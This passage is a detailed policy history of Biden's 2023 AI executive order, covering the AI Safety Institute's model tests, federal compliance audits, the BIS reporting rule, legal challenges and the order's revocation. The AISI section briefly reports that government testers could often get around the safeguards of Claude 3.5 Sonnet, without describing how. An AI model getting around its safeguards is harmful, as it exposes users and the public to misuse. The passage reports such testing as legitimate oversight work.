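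The Department of Homeland Security's AI Safety and Security Board was to advise the secretary and the operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and transport networks, but it could only make recommendations. Its 22 initial members included technology executives, infrastructure operators, public officials, civil rights advocates and academics. One was Fei-Fei Li, co-director of the Stanford institute that tracked the order. The board had met three times by October 2024.

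Other safety tasks also resulted in reports. Homeland Security assessed how AI might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and published selected findings from its report to the president. The Defense Department had to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies, whose committee was not due to hold its first meeting until June 2024.

### Tasks that had to wait for other tasks

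Some instructions took effect only once an agency had finished an earlier one, and the order was revoked before several of them could be completed. The Commerce Department had to report on ways to label and detect AI-generated content, then turn the report into guidance. The White House budget office was then to tell agencies how to label their own material, possibly as late as 21 June 2025. Agencies also had to check whether their public data could help someone build weapons of mass destruction. According to the tracker, the latest deadline for that check was 22 January 2025, two days after the revocation.

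One of these later steps could have made the government's safety advice binding. In April 2024, Homeland Security published safety guidelines for the owners of critical infrastructure. The president's national security adviser and the budget director had until 22 December to coordinate steps "to mandate such guidelines", in whole or in part, through regulation or other means. The White House's October 2024 progress statement listed the guidelines but no mandate. Even if officials had met the December deadline, an agency would have had less than a month to propose and finish a rule before the order was revoked in January 2025.

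### The AI Safety Institute

On 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced that her department would set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) within NIST to help carry it out. The order had not mentioned the institute, which later tested new models for the government. Vice President Kamala Harris presented AISI in Britain, where governments were meeting for the first AI Safety Summit. In February 2024, Raimondo named the institute's leaders and launched a consortium of companies and other organizations to work with it.

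Congress had passed no law to establish the US AI Safety Institute, which began as an administrative decision under NIST's existing powers. In October 2024, Biden issued a National Security Memorandum, also a product of the order, that made the institute the center of the government's testing of advanced models. The White House called the memorandum the institute's "formal charter".

On 29 August 2024 AISI announced voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The agreements allowed government staff to run tests themselves, which the order could not require companies to permit.

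The first model tested under them was an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AISI worked with its British counterpart, the UK AI Safety Institute, and both had access for a limited period before Anthropic released the model on 22 October 2024. In their technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) list four subjects:

- biological capabilities;
- cyber capabilities;
- software and AI development;
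- how well the model's safeguards worked.

The institutes compared the model with others already available, because a score is hard to interpret without knowing what people could already do. They gave Anthropic their findings before the release and published them about four weeks after it.

In biology, the model matched human experts at some research tasks when it could use specialist software for analyzing DNA and proteins. In cyber tests, it performed about as well as the best model in the comparison. Testers could often get around the versions of the safeguards they tried. *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, from the Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied for stricter AI rules, calls the biology and safeguard results "significant shortcomings". That is a fair description of the safeguards, but the biology result is harder to judge, because skill at research tasks also helps honest scientists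 and does not show that a beginner could make a weapon.

The tests were less of a joint effort than the announcement suggested. According to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024), the institutes ran their own tests in parallel, and the published biology results came only from the American side. Two teams with different methods may still catch more problems than a single joint team would.

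In December 2024, the US and UK AI Safety Institutes published test results for OpenAI's o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. They again tested biology, cyber capabilities, and software and AI development, but this time not safeguards. On cyber tasks, o1 did somewhat better than the models it was compared with.

In October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore AI Safety Institutes jointly tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that was already public, to practice running a test across three countries. They used standard sets of questions and acknowledged that models had probably become too good at some of them for the scores to mean much.

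### Rules for agencies and computing for researchers

On 28 March 2024, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issued memorandum M-24-10 on agencies' own use of AI. Each agency had to appoint a chief AI officer and follow minimum practices, such as testing and monitoring, wherever AI could affect people's rights or safety. Unlike NIST's guidance for companies, M-24-10 was binding, because agencies answer to the president.

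Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) reports that 86 percent of large agencies filed a compliance plan or a statement about their AI use. Only 12 percent of the agencies covered by a similar requirement in Trump's 2019 order had published a plan. But 89 percent of the publicly named chief AI officers already held another senior post, and 65 percent of agencies did not ask Congress for money specifically for AI. Nine of the 42 agencies that filed plans explained in detail how their safeguards for generative AI worked.

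The National Science Foundation launched the National AI Research Resource pilot on 24 January 2024, four days ahead of the deadline, with help from other agencies and 25 outside partners. The pilot gave computer time, data and access to models to academic researchers, who can seldom afford the computing that large AI companies use. The first 35 projects received support in May 2024, and more than 150 research teams had access by late October.

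### Three checks on progress

The White House, Stanford HAI and GAO each reported on how well agencies had carried out the order.

| Who checked | What they checked | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, October 2024 | All actions due in the first year | Reports from the agencies | More than 100 actions, all complete and on schedule |
| Stanford HAI, at 90 days | 21 requirements that were due and that the White House called complete | Public evidence beyond the White House's own statement | 11 implemented, 8 in progress, 2 unconfirmed |
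| Stanford HAI, at 180 days | 69 requirements that were due and that the White House called complete | The same | 49 confirmed |
| GAO, September 2024 | 13 requirements on management and hiring, due by the end of March 2024 | Agency documents and interviews | 13 fully implemented |

The White House's total is a plausible count of the actions due, since Stanford's figures imply about 102 deadlines in the first year. The claim that agencies completed every action on schedule is doubtful.

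Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) counted a requirement as done if an official document, an announcement or independent reporting showed that the agency had completed the work. At 90 days, it confirmed 11 of 21 requirements, or 52 percent. It marked another eight "in progress" because an agency had done only part of the work, the extent of the work was unclear, or the task was a continuing one. Including those eight brings the total to 19 of 21, or 90 percent.

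Agencies may have completed some of the requirements that Stanford could not confirm. The Commerce Department did not disclose its dealings with companies under the Defense Production Act, for example, and Homeland Security withheld details of weak points in infrastructure. But secrecy does not explain every gap. The Transportation Department had little reason to hide a new working group on AI, yet the researchers found no evidence outside the White House statement that it had set one up.

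At 180 days, the share of requirements that Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* could confirm as implemented had risen to 71 percent (49 of 69). This was a clear improvement on earlier AI mandates, for which a previous Stanford study could confirm fewer than 40 percent.

Stanford HAI could also be generous in judging whether agencies had done what they were told. Biden had told the Labor Department to publish advice for employers that covered, at a minimum, the risk of workers losing their jobs to AI. Stanford HAI marked this "implemented" based on a web page for federal contractors, though it noted that the page did not mention job losses.

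GAO had better access to evidence, since its auditors could request internal documents and question officials. But GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covers a narrow and fairly easy set of requirements. The auditors chose requirements that applied across government, had early deadlines and called for a clear product, such as a new council or guidance on pay. One required a federal technology board only to "consider" prioritizing AI projects. The board discussed the idea at two meetings in November 2023, and GAO counted the requirement as met.

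GAO's perfect score included work that was late or still in draft. The General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, had until January 2024 to issue a framework for approving AI cloud services. It issued the final version on 27 June, five months late, and GAO still rated the task "fully implemented". GAO also gave OMB full marks for its instructions on listing agencies' uses of AI, although OMB had issued the existing version before Biden signed the order and had only drafted the update.

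These cases are hard to reconcile with the White House's claim that agencies met every deadline, unless a draft counts as completion, and officials do seem to have counted drafts. In July 2024 the White House announced that agencies had completed every 270-day action on schedule, and the first product it listed was the draft of AI 800-1, released "for public comment". The order had required NIST to "establish" guidelines within those 270 days. The White House also said in the announcement that the report on open-weight models was ready but not yet public. That arguably met the requirement, because Biden had asked for the report to be submitted to him.

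Most of the difference between 52, 71 and 100 percent therefore comes from what each organization counted as proof and which requirements it checked. Agencies may also have become better at publishing evidence during the year. None of the figures is a good estimate of how much of the whole order agencies carried out.

Neither Stanford nor GAO audited the finished work on the tasks most relevant to frontier models. Stanford last updated the status of each requirement in June 2024, before the July deadline for NIST's guidance, the Energy Department's tools and the open-weights report. The 13 requirements GAO checked included none from the order's safety section.

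### Whether developers changed what they did

All three checks measured whether agencies had done what they were told to do. NIST, for example, met a requirement to publish guidance when it published the guidance, whether or not any developer followed it. Because the order was meant to make AI safer, its effect on companies matters more, but there is little evidence on whether or how they changed what they did.

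The clearest change was that some developers sent reports to the government. In October 2024, the White House said companies had told the Commerce Department about their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large computing clusters. The department had required these reports under the Defense Production Act, so they went beyond the companies' earlier voluntary promises.

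The effect of NIST's guidance is much harder to show. The White House said in July 2024 that organizations had "widely adopted" the original AI Risk Management Framework, but gave no figures. That framework is older than the order and addresses any organization that uses AI, such as a bank or a hospital, so its adoption is weak evidence about frontier developers. In July 2023, the leading developers had already promised to test their models, and Anthropic published its own policy on testing for dangerous abilities that September. If they tested more in 2024, the order may have been one of several reasons.

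AISI's early-access agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were the first of their kind between American government testers and either company. Early access gave the companies an outside opinion while they could still act on it. But AISI could not delay a release or require a fix, and either company could have stopped cooperating without breaching the order.

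## January 2024 to January 2025: the reporting rule that was proposed and not finished

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent companies a questionnaire on 26 January 2024 to begin the reporting that Biden had ordered in October 2023, two days before the order's deadline. A separate proposed rule, on the foreign customers of American cloud companies, was published on 29 January. In September, BIS proposed a permanent reporting rule to follow the questionnaire. Neither rule was final when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

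### The survey of January 2024

The survey was mandatory and, according to the proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), went to companies that BIS had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. There seems to be no published list or count of the recipients, and section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA) generally bars the government from disclosing what companies report under it. The fullest account of the answers is the White House's statement of October 2024, which mentions red-team results but not whether any were alarming or whether every company answered in full.

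The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) calls this a "pilot survey". It was weak as a permanent arrangement because BIS could only survey companies it already knew about, and a company's answers would go out of date as soon as it planned another model. Biden had asked for reports "on an ongoing basis", and a rule would make companies come forward on their own and keep reporting.

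### How the proposed rule would have worked

BIS published the proposal on 11 September 2024 and took comments until 11 October. The rule would have applied to American citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under US law, and anyone located in the United States. They would have had to email BIS every quarter if they were conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or acquiring, building or coming to possess a computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. The same requirement would have applied if they planned to do either within six months.

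A plan would therefore have been enough to trigger the duty, as Inside Government Contracts' *Every Quarter on the Quarter* (2024) pointed out. The company would have sent a short email, and BIS would have replied with detailed questions on the subjects listed in the order, such as red-team results. The rule would also have let BIS ask about other topics, so companies could not have known in advance how much they would have to disclose.

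Suppose the rule had been in force by April 2025, and a developer planned a single training run of 2 × 10^26 operations from 1 August to 20 September, with nothing after it. The dates on which BIS writes to the company are invented, but the deadlines follow from the rule.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 15 April 2025 | The company notifies BIS of activities planned until 15 October |
| 1 May | BIS sends its questions |
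| 31 May | Answers are due, after 30 days |
| 10 June | BIS tells the company that its answer about storing the weights is incomplete |
| 24 June | A revised answer is due, after 14 days |
| 1 July | BIS asks the company to clarify how it will guard the training cluster |
| 8 July | The clarification is due, after 7 days, unless BIS grants more time |
| 15 July | The company sends its next notice, with the run still planned |
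| 15 October | The company reports the finished run, and BIS can ask about red-team results |
| 15 January 2026 to 15 July 2027 | The company sends seven quarterly emails affirming that it has no such activity |

If the revised answer of 24 June were still incomplete, BIS could give the company another 14 days to revise it, and could repeat this until the answer was complete. The company would be in contact with BIS for 27 months about a seven-week run, though for the last 18 months it would only have to send a brief email each quarter. A leading developer would probably never complete the seven quarters, because each new run would restart them.

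Under the proposed rule's quarterly timetable, a developer could have trained a model and put it on sale before BIS heard of it. A developer that decided on 20 April to start training on 1 May would not have owed BIS a notice until 15 July, and a cluster at the reporting threshold can complete a run of 10^26 operations in about a month. Such cases would probably have been rare, since companies usually plan their largest runs well ahead. A separate duty to notify BIS before a release would have prevented them, but the rule did not include one.

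BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the proposed rule's thresholds at the time, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It noted that "all or virtually all models in use" fell below the threshold for models. It estimated that reporting would take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or about two months' work for one employee.

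The penalties were also small. The maximum fine for failing to supply information under the DPA is $10,000, according to the Congressional Research Service. A training run above the threshold would have cost $70 million or more. A bill before Congress in 2026 would raise the maximum to $100,000. A large developer would presumably have worried more about its relations with the government than about either fine.

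### What changed from the order

BIS kept the order's headline numbers for general models and clusters but altered several of the terms around them.

| Subject | The order's interim terms | The proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Network links in a cluster | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Location of a cluster | A single datacenter | No such condition |
| Speed of a cluster | Theoretical maximum | Theoretical maximum for AI training, "without sparsity" |
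| Biological models above 10^23 operations | Covered with the rest | Left to a separate survey |
| Who reports on models | "Companies" | Any covered person or organization, including universities |
| Meaning of "training" | Undefined | Any process by which a model learns from data, including fine-tuning |

Raising the minimum link speed in the definition of a cluster would have excluded some older machines. Clusters of Nvidia's A100 chips typically used links of 200 gigabits per second, and clusters of its successor, the H100, used 400, so the new minimum fell between the two. Dropping the single-datacenter condition could have brought in more machines, because an owner could no longer avoid the reporting duty by spreading chips over several linked sites. This might not have worked, because the rule still referred to "data center networking", and an owner might have argued that the phrase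 did not cover a cable between two sites.

Chipmakers often advertise the higher speed made possible by sparsity, a technique that lets a chip skip some of the zeros in a calculation. BIS settled one dispute about how to measure a cluster by leaving sparsity out. It still did not specify a number format, and the choice of format could change the number of chips needed to reach the threshold by a factor of two.

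The order did not say whether fine-tuning and reinforcement learning counted as training. The proposed rule counts both, but it applies the threshold to "any AI model training run" and does not explain whether several runs on the same model add up. If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 is above the threshold, but each run is below it. BIS could have fixed this with one sentence in a final rule.

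BIS gave no reason for leaving biological models to a separate survey, and it is unclear whether it ever sent one. One likely advantage was that this kept small laboratories, which can afford runs of that size, out of a rule that BIS had certified would not significantly affect small organizations. The drawback was that the rule did not cover the models for which Biden had set the strictest threshold.

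### What commenters asked for

BIS specifically asked the public how often companies should report, how it should collect and store the information, and where to set the thresholds.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, supported the effort. In its comments, CCIA (2024) asked BIS to require reports once or twice a year instead of quarterly and to add safeguards. An annual report would have been much less useful as a warning, since a company can plan, train and release a model within a year. The request for safeguards is easier to support, because BIS itself called the information "extremely sensitive" and a government file on how each leading developer protects its weights would be an obvious target for foreign spies.

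In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally favors light regulation of technology, objected to the compute thresholds. BIS could do little to satisfy this objection, because any test of a model's abilities would have come too late to give notice of a planned training run.

In its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, recommends a voluntary channel through which individual employees and outsiders could report to BIS, and a larger role for independent evaluators. These recommendations addressed a real weakness in the proposed rule, under which BIS would have relied almost entirely on each company's description of its own tests. An employee who thought that description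 misleading would have had no official way to tell BIS under the rule.

### Whether the Defense Production Act could support the rule

BIS relied on section 705 of the DPA, which expressly allows the government to demand information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. BIS therefore had to explain why reports on AI safety belonged in such a study.

BIS first argued that manufacturers of aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software already use AI and will need the most capable models to stay competitive, so the government should know who is building those models and whether it needs to stimulate more development. Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* pointed out that this could lead to government funding for developers, which is a traditional use of the Act. BIS then argued that the armed forces cannot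 depend on models that behave unpredictably or that an enemy can tamper with, so the government also needs test results and security details. Finally, it argued that adversaries might use such models to develop weapons, and that officials must know about the models' dangerous abilities to decide which defenses to pay for.

The argument is strongest at the beginning, because industry surveys are meant to find out who can supply a product that the military needs. The last step could justify an inquiry into almost any dangerous technology, whether or not the military wanted to buy it.

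Critics replied that a statute about defense supplies could not support continuing oversight of AI safety. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally uses its surveys to collect information on matters such as employment, finances, production and supply chains. Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* gives a recent survey of the semiconductor industry as an example. The AI rule would instead have added what Skadden's *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty* (2024) calls "ongoing periodic reporting". The critics could also cite the BIS press release, which described the information as vital for "ensuring these technologies meet stringent standards for safety and reliability". A safety regulator would describe its work in similar terms, although the rule contained no standards for a model to meet.

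The complaint fits a wider one about the Act. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime measure into a general tool of economic intervention by stretching the meaning of national defense. But Congress has also broadened the Act's definition of national defense, as the Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* notes. The definition now includes homeland security and critical infrastructure protection, and a model that helps attackers break into power grids is plainly relevant to both.

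On the text alone, BIS seems to have had a good answer to the complaint about frequency, because Section 705 allows the president to require reports "by regulation" and does not limit them to one per company. The complaint about purpose was harder to answer, because Biden's order presented the reports mainly as a safety measure and BIS had to fit them into a study of the defense industry afterward.

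The Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* on 28 June 2024 made the outcome of any legal challenge to the rule less predictable. The Court overruled the *Chevron* doctrine, under which judges had for 40 years accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means. If a company had challenged the rule, BIS could no longer have won merely by showing that its reading of section 705 was reasonable.

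The decision would have hurt BIS less than it hurt many other agencies, though. The Court accepted that Congress may give an agency discretion, and it mentioned "appropriate" as a word that leaves an agency some flexibility. Section 705 contains that word and also refers to the president's discretion. A judge would still have had to decide where that discretion ended, and in particular whether collecting red-team results counts as administering the DPA.

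Challengers might also have invoked the major questions doctrine, which requires clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a matter of vast economic or political significance. This argument looks weaker because paperwork for at most 15 large companies is a modest burden, and the rule would not have let BIS stop anyone from training or selling a model. The argument would have been stronger against a licensing system.

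No court is known to have ruled on the January survey or the September proposal. Courts do not normally review a rule until it is final, so there was nothing to challenge in the proposal. A company could have refused to answer the survey and contested the demand, but the leading developers had already promised the White House to share information about risks, and presumably saw little to gain from going to court.

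### The expiry of the Act

The DPA's expiry date also weakened the rule's legal basis. Congress had passed its last multi-year renewal of the Act in 2018, and most of it lapsed from 30 September 2025 until November 2025. According to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*, agencies could not issue military suppliers new contracts with priority over a company's other customers during the lapse, but existing priority contracts remained valid.

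The lapse would probably not have stopped AI reporting, because the power to demand information lasts two years longer than the rest of the Act. Congress has since kept the whole Act in force through short extensions. The latest moved the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). Congress attached it to a bill originally meant to extend trade preferences for African countries, and Trump signed the bill on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

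The Congressional Research Service reported that the longer renewal a House committee approved in April 2026 had no companion bill in the Senate by August. The bill would also give the committee that coordinates the Act's use a subcommittee to study how AI and other emerging technologies affect national defense. If Congress passes the bill, a future president could more easily argue that AI falls within the Act's purposes, though a duty to study AI is much weaker than a power to supervise the companies that make it.

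### The proposal on foreign cloud customers

The cloud proposal of 29 January 2024 relied on the authority of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and carried out orders from two presidents. In January 2021, Trump had ordered the Commerce Department to require American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. Biden's order extended the identity checks to foreign resellers and added reports on the training of large models.

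Blank Rome's *US Department of Commerce Publishes Proposed Rule Imposing Know Your Customer* divides the proposal into three parts. Cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to run a written program for identifying customers. The department would have gained the power to restrict or forbid access to American cloud services for particular foreign people or for people in certain countries. The companies would also have had to report any foreign customer they knew to be training a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity.

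The definition of knowing was fairly strict. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that it included awareness of a high probability, which officials could infer if a company had deliberately avoided finding out. A cloud company can see how much computing a customer uses but often cannot see what the customer is making. If a new foreign customer rented 50,000 chips for two months, the company might have had to ask what they were for or risk a finding that it had deliberately avoided finding out.

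The proposal covered much more than AI. In *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, Slack, Duffy and colleagues describe an "expansive" definition of cloud services that included proxy services, networks that speed up websites by storing copies of them, and services that turn web addresses into numerical ones. Many companies that would never host a large training run would have had to check their foreign customers' identities. The AI training provision, which might have affected a handful of providers, was part of a much larger and more expensive scheme.

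### Why neither proposal became final

BIS had not finished either rule by 20 January 2025, and no final version of either is known. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in Georgetown University's AGORA archive of AI laws and policies, lists the cloud proposal as not enacted, based on text collected in March 2025. It is unclear whether BIS ever formally withdrew either proposal.

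The reporting rule seems to have gone unfinished mainly because BIS started late. It published the proposal 317 days after Biden signed the order and 131 days before the revocation. After the 30-day comment period, BIS had 101 days to consider the comments, revise the text and take it through the White House's review of significant regulations, which alone can last up to 90 days. Trump, who had promised to revoke the order on which the rule was based, won the election on 5 November, 25 days after comments closed, and officials may then have seen little point in hurrying.

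The January survey probably also reduced the pressure to finish the rule. It gave the government a first set of answers almost at once, and BIS could have sent another survey at any time. The survey was nearly as good as a rule for getting information about the leading developers in 2024, but it was a poor long-term substitute because someone in the Commerce Department had to decide to send each new one.

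Lack of time is a less convincing explanation for the cloud proposal. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* gives 29 April 2024 as the end of the 90-day comment period, which left BIS almost nine months to finish the rule. BIS does not seem to have explained the delay. The proposal's breadth is a likely cause, since each extra type of service it covered meant more companies with objections to answer. Progress had been slow from the start. The proposal appeared three years after Trump's order, and Friedman (2024) called it "long-awaited" in *Commerce Dept. proposes rule establishing parameters to verify foreign customers*.

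BIS could issue rules faster under other laws. In Biden's last week in office, it published a large rule restricting exports of AI chips and the weights of the most capable models. The export-control statute it used let it issue the rule first and take comments afterward.

The reporting rule carried out Biden's order, so after the revocation BIS no longer had an instruction to finish it, even though section 705 itself was unchanged. The cloud proposal kept part of its basis because Trump did not revoke his own 2021 order on identity checks. His new administration could have finished that part under the 2021 order.

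## 2024 to 2025: opposition to the order, its revocation and what remained

Republicans began attacking Biden's order within weeks. On 13 December 2023 Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, told administration officials that the president's use of the Defense Production Act was inconsistent and concerning. Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023) reported her objection that Biden had invoked the Act for AI but not to speed up environmental permits for semiconductor production. That month, Trump promised at a rally in Iowa to cancel the order on his first day back in office.

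### Who supported the order

Democrats in Congress mostly defended the order as a start on work that Congress should finish. The best record of the parties' argument is the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), the transcript of a subcommittee hearing on 21 March 2024. Gerald Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, pointed out that witnesses Republicans chose for an earlier hearing had praised the order, though they also wanted Congress to act. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, the Democrats' witness, said Biden had turned to the Defense Production Act because Congress had not legislated.

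Civil rights advocates valued the order's sections on discrimination, workers and public services. Amba Kak, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of large technology companies, told TIME in July 2024 that the order was "one of the biggest achievements in the last decade in AI policy". Ami Fields-Meyer, who had worked on it in the White House, warned that repeal would end protections against biased decisions. *The AI Dangers of a Second Trump Presidency*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, added that Trump's allies wanted to leave safety checks to the companies that profit from AI. In December 2023, The Tech Oversight Project (2023) and more than ten allied groups had commended the order but asked the White House to do more to stop Google, Apple, Meta and Amazon from dominating the market.

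AI safety organizations had a narrower interest in the order, since only about a tenth of its tasks concerned frontier models. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told TIME that Democrats and Republicans both wanted safety legislation. A June 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, a group that favors stronger AI rules, partly supports this. Three-quarters of respondents in each party preferred "a careful controlled approach" to racing to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. But people who favor caution may still dislike a particular order, especially one signed by the other party's president.

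The frontier developers' views are harder to establish. The leading ones had already promised the White House to test their models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had asked for licensing, which would have been much stricter than anything in the order. Their trade groups are a poor guide because they took different positions. Amazon, Google and Meta belonged to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which supported the Commerce Department's reporting effort in October 2024. They also belonged to NetChoice, whose vice president, Carl Szabo, had welcomed the prospect of repeal that July. BSA, which represents Microsoft and other software companies, avoided taking a side. Its policy chief told Fortune (2024) that there was "a lot of similarity" between the Trump and Biden administrations' approaches to AI.

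### The case against the reporting duties

Critics in Congress and the think tanks focused on the reporting duties in section 4.2. At the March 2024 hearing, Nancy Mace, the subcommittee's Republican chair, called the use of the Defense Production Act to impose these duties "quite frankly, illegal". She cited a letter to the commerce secretary from 20 state attorneys general, who argued that the Act lets the government promote production but not regulate a new technology.

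Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which promotes emerging technologies, gave the most careful version of the argument:

- The Act deals with threats to American industry's ability to supply what national defense needs, and the United States already led the world in supplying AI.
- Even if there were such a threat, collecting reports would not produce any more AI.
- Congress was considering 28 AI bills, and a president could not use the Act to get ahead of it.

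If Chilson's first two points were right, many ordinary surveys under the Act would also be unlawful, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) surveys industries partly to find out whether they have a supply problem, and no survey produces anything by itself. The third point is a better argument about how laws should be made, but a pending bill does not suspend a power Congress has already granted. The harder legal question was whether safety reports served the Act's purpose at all. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, argued that they did not, because the Act was meant for producing, stockpiling and acquiring tangible goods. Luke Nicastro, the Congressional Research Service's specialist on the Act, was more neutral. In testimony quoted by Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, he said the order raised a question about where Congress thought the Act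 should apply.

Some critics overstated what the order required. Mace said developers would have to notify the government if they were "even considering developing new AI systems" and hand over secrets "on a daily basis". The reporting duty covered only models above the compute thresholds, and the order required reports on an "ongoing" basis, which BIS later proposed to make quarterly. Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian Cato Institute said companies would have to submit to red-teaming run by the government, but they only had to share the results of their own tests.

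Mace's point about security was stronger. She cited a warning from John Villasenor of Brookings that the reports would amount to a "target list" for foreign adversaries. Hackers had broken into the commerce secretary's email account in 2023. The risk of a breach was a good reason to collect less information or guard it better, though the government already holds secrets at least as dangerous, including designs for nuclear weapons.

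### Small firms, open models and equity

Szabo told TIME that the order created "complex burdens on small businesses". JD Vance, then a senator, told a Senate hearing in July 2024 that premature regulation would entrench the largest technology companies. These objections are weak as complaints about the reporting duties, because only a handful of very wealthy companies could reach the general threshold. They are stronger against the much lower threshold for biological models, which a small company could have crossed.

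The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz objected to the compute threshold itself. In December 2023, Horowitz criticized attempts to regulate "math, FLOPs and R&D" (FLOPs, or floating-point operations, are the threshold's unit) and promised that their firm would back candidates who agreed and oppose those who did not. Andreessen said on a podcast that "onerous regulations" would hold America back while China advanced. Few startups in their portfolio could have afforded a training run above 10^26 operations in 2024, so they were probably more worried about future rules. A later secretary of commerce could have lowered the threshold without a vote in Congress, and a future law could have used it for the licenses that Altman wanted.

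Supporters of open-source AI shared that worry. Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024) reported that they saw Altman's licensing proposal as a threat and thought companies with closed models had too much influence over the debate. But the order only asked the Commerce Department to study open models. Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani, in *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, called it "good news on paper" but warned that much depended on the details. In comments to the department, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, opposed broad regulation of open models "based on speculative risks". CDT (2024) set out the benefits of openness at length. In July 2024, the department advised against restrictions, largely as these groups had asked.

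Equity received less attention at the hearing than in the later campaign. Of the three critical witnesses, only Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, used his opening statement to attack the order's language on algorithmic discrimination. He said this language, together with pressure on the Federal Trade Commission to police AI, could lead to a new regulatory regime that Congress had not authorized. Mace asked the witnesses whether the government should decide what counts as disinformation, but she welcomed the order's plans to hire AI specialists. Chilson accepted much of what the order said about the government's own use of AI.

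Chilson also thought the order defined AI so broadly that agencies might regulate everyday software, such as insurance models. That was a reasonable concern about the order's many instructions to agencies. However, Biden had copied the definition from a law Congress passed in 2020, and Trump used the same one in his AI order of January 2025.

### The promise of repeal

In Iowa, Trump pledged to cancel the order and "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens", according to Lovelace (2024). Cancelling the order became party policy on 8 July 2024, when the Republican Party (2024) published its election platform. AI appeared in two sentences of the platform's chapter on the economy, between cryptocurrency and space exploration, and was not among its 20 headline promises. Republicans promised to repeal a "dangerous" order that "hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing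 ideas", and to support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" in its place.

The platform repeated only the general objection about innovation from the March hearing, and did not mention the DPA, compute thresholds, safety reports or small firms. The campaign did not respond when Fortune and TIME asked about its plans. Horowitz read the promise aloud on a podcast, said it "sounds like a good plan to me", and added that he and Andreessen had discussed their proposals with Trump over dinner. They may have influenced the platform, but Trump had made his pledge in Iowa seven months earlier.

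Thierer blamed Biden for the partisan turn, saying in a statement republished in R Street Institute's *Trump pledges to ax Biden’s AI executive order* that the order had "derailed the bipartisan momentum for legislative action". His claim may be true, but it is hard to show. Congress had not been close to passing a law on frontier models before the order, and in July 2024 TIME counted more than 80 AI bills and thought none of them likely to pass soon. Fields-Meyer, on the other side, also wanted legislation, because it would make AI policy more stable.

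By the order's first anniversary, its supporters hoped that a new president would find it inconvenient to undo. Axios predicted that agencies would have carried out most of it before anyone could repeal it. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, said it would make no sense for either candidate to throw the work away and start again.

### One line in a list of 78

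Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148. Biden's order is the 59th of the 78 items on the revocation list, in section 2(ggg), which gives only its number, date and title. In the new order's purpose section, the White House criticized diversity programs, open borders and "climate extremism" but did not mention AI.

The line canceled the order but not what agencies had done under it. Section 3(b) therefore required the heads of two White House policy councils to review agency actions under all 78 items and to rescind, replace or amend those actions "as appropriate". Section 3(c) required the national security adviser to review every national security memorandum Biden had issued and recommend by 6 March which ones to rescind. The memorandums under review included the one from October 2024 that had put the AI Safety Institute at the center of the government's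 model testing.

*President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025), an alert that the law firm Wiley sent to clients two days after the revocation, noted that Trump had left in place two orders from Biden's last weeks, one on AI datacenters and one on cybersecurity. It described the fate of many efforts under the 2023 order as uncertain.

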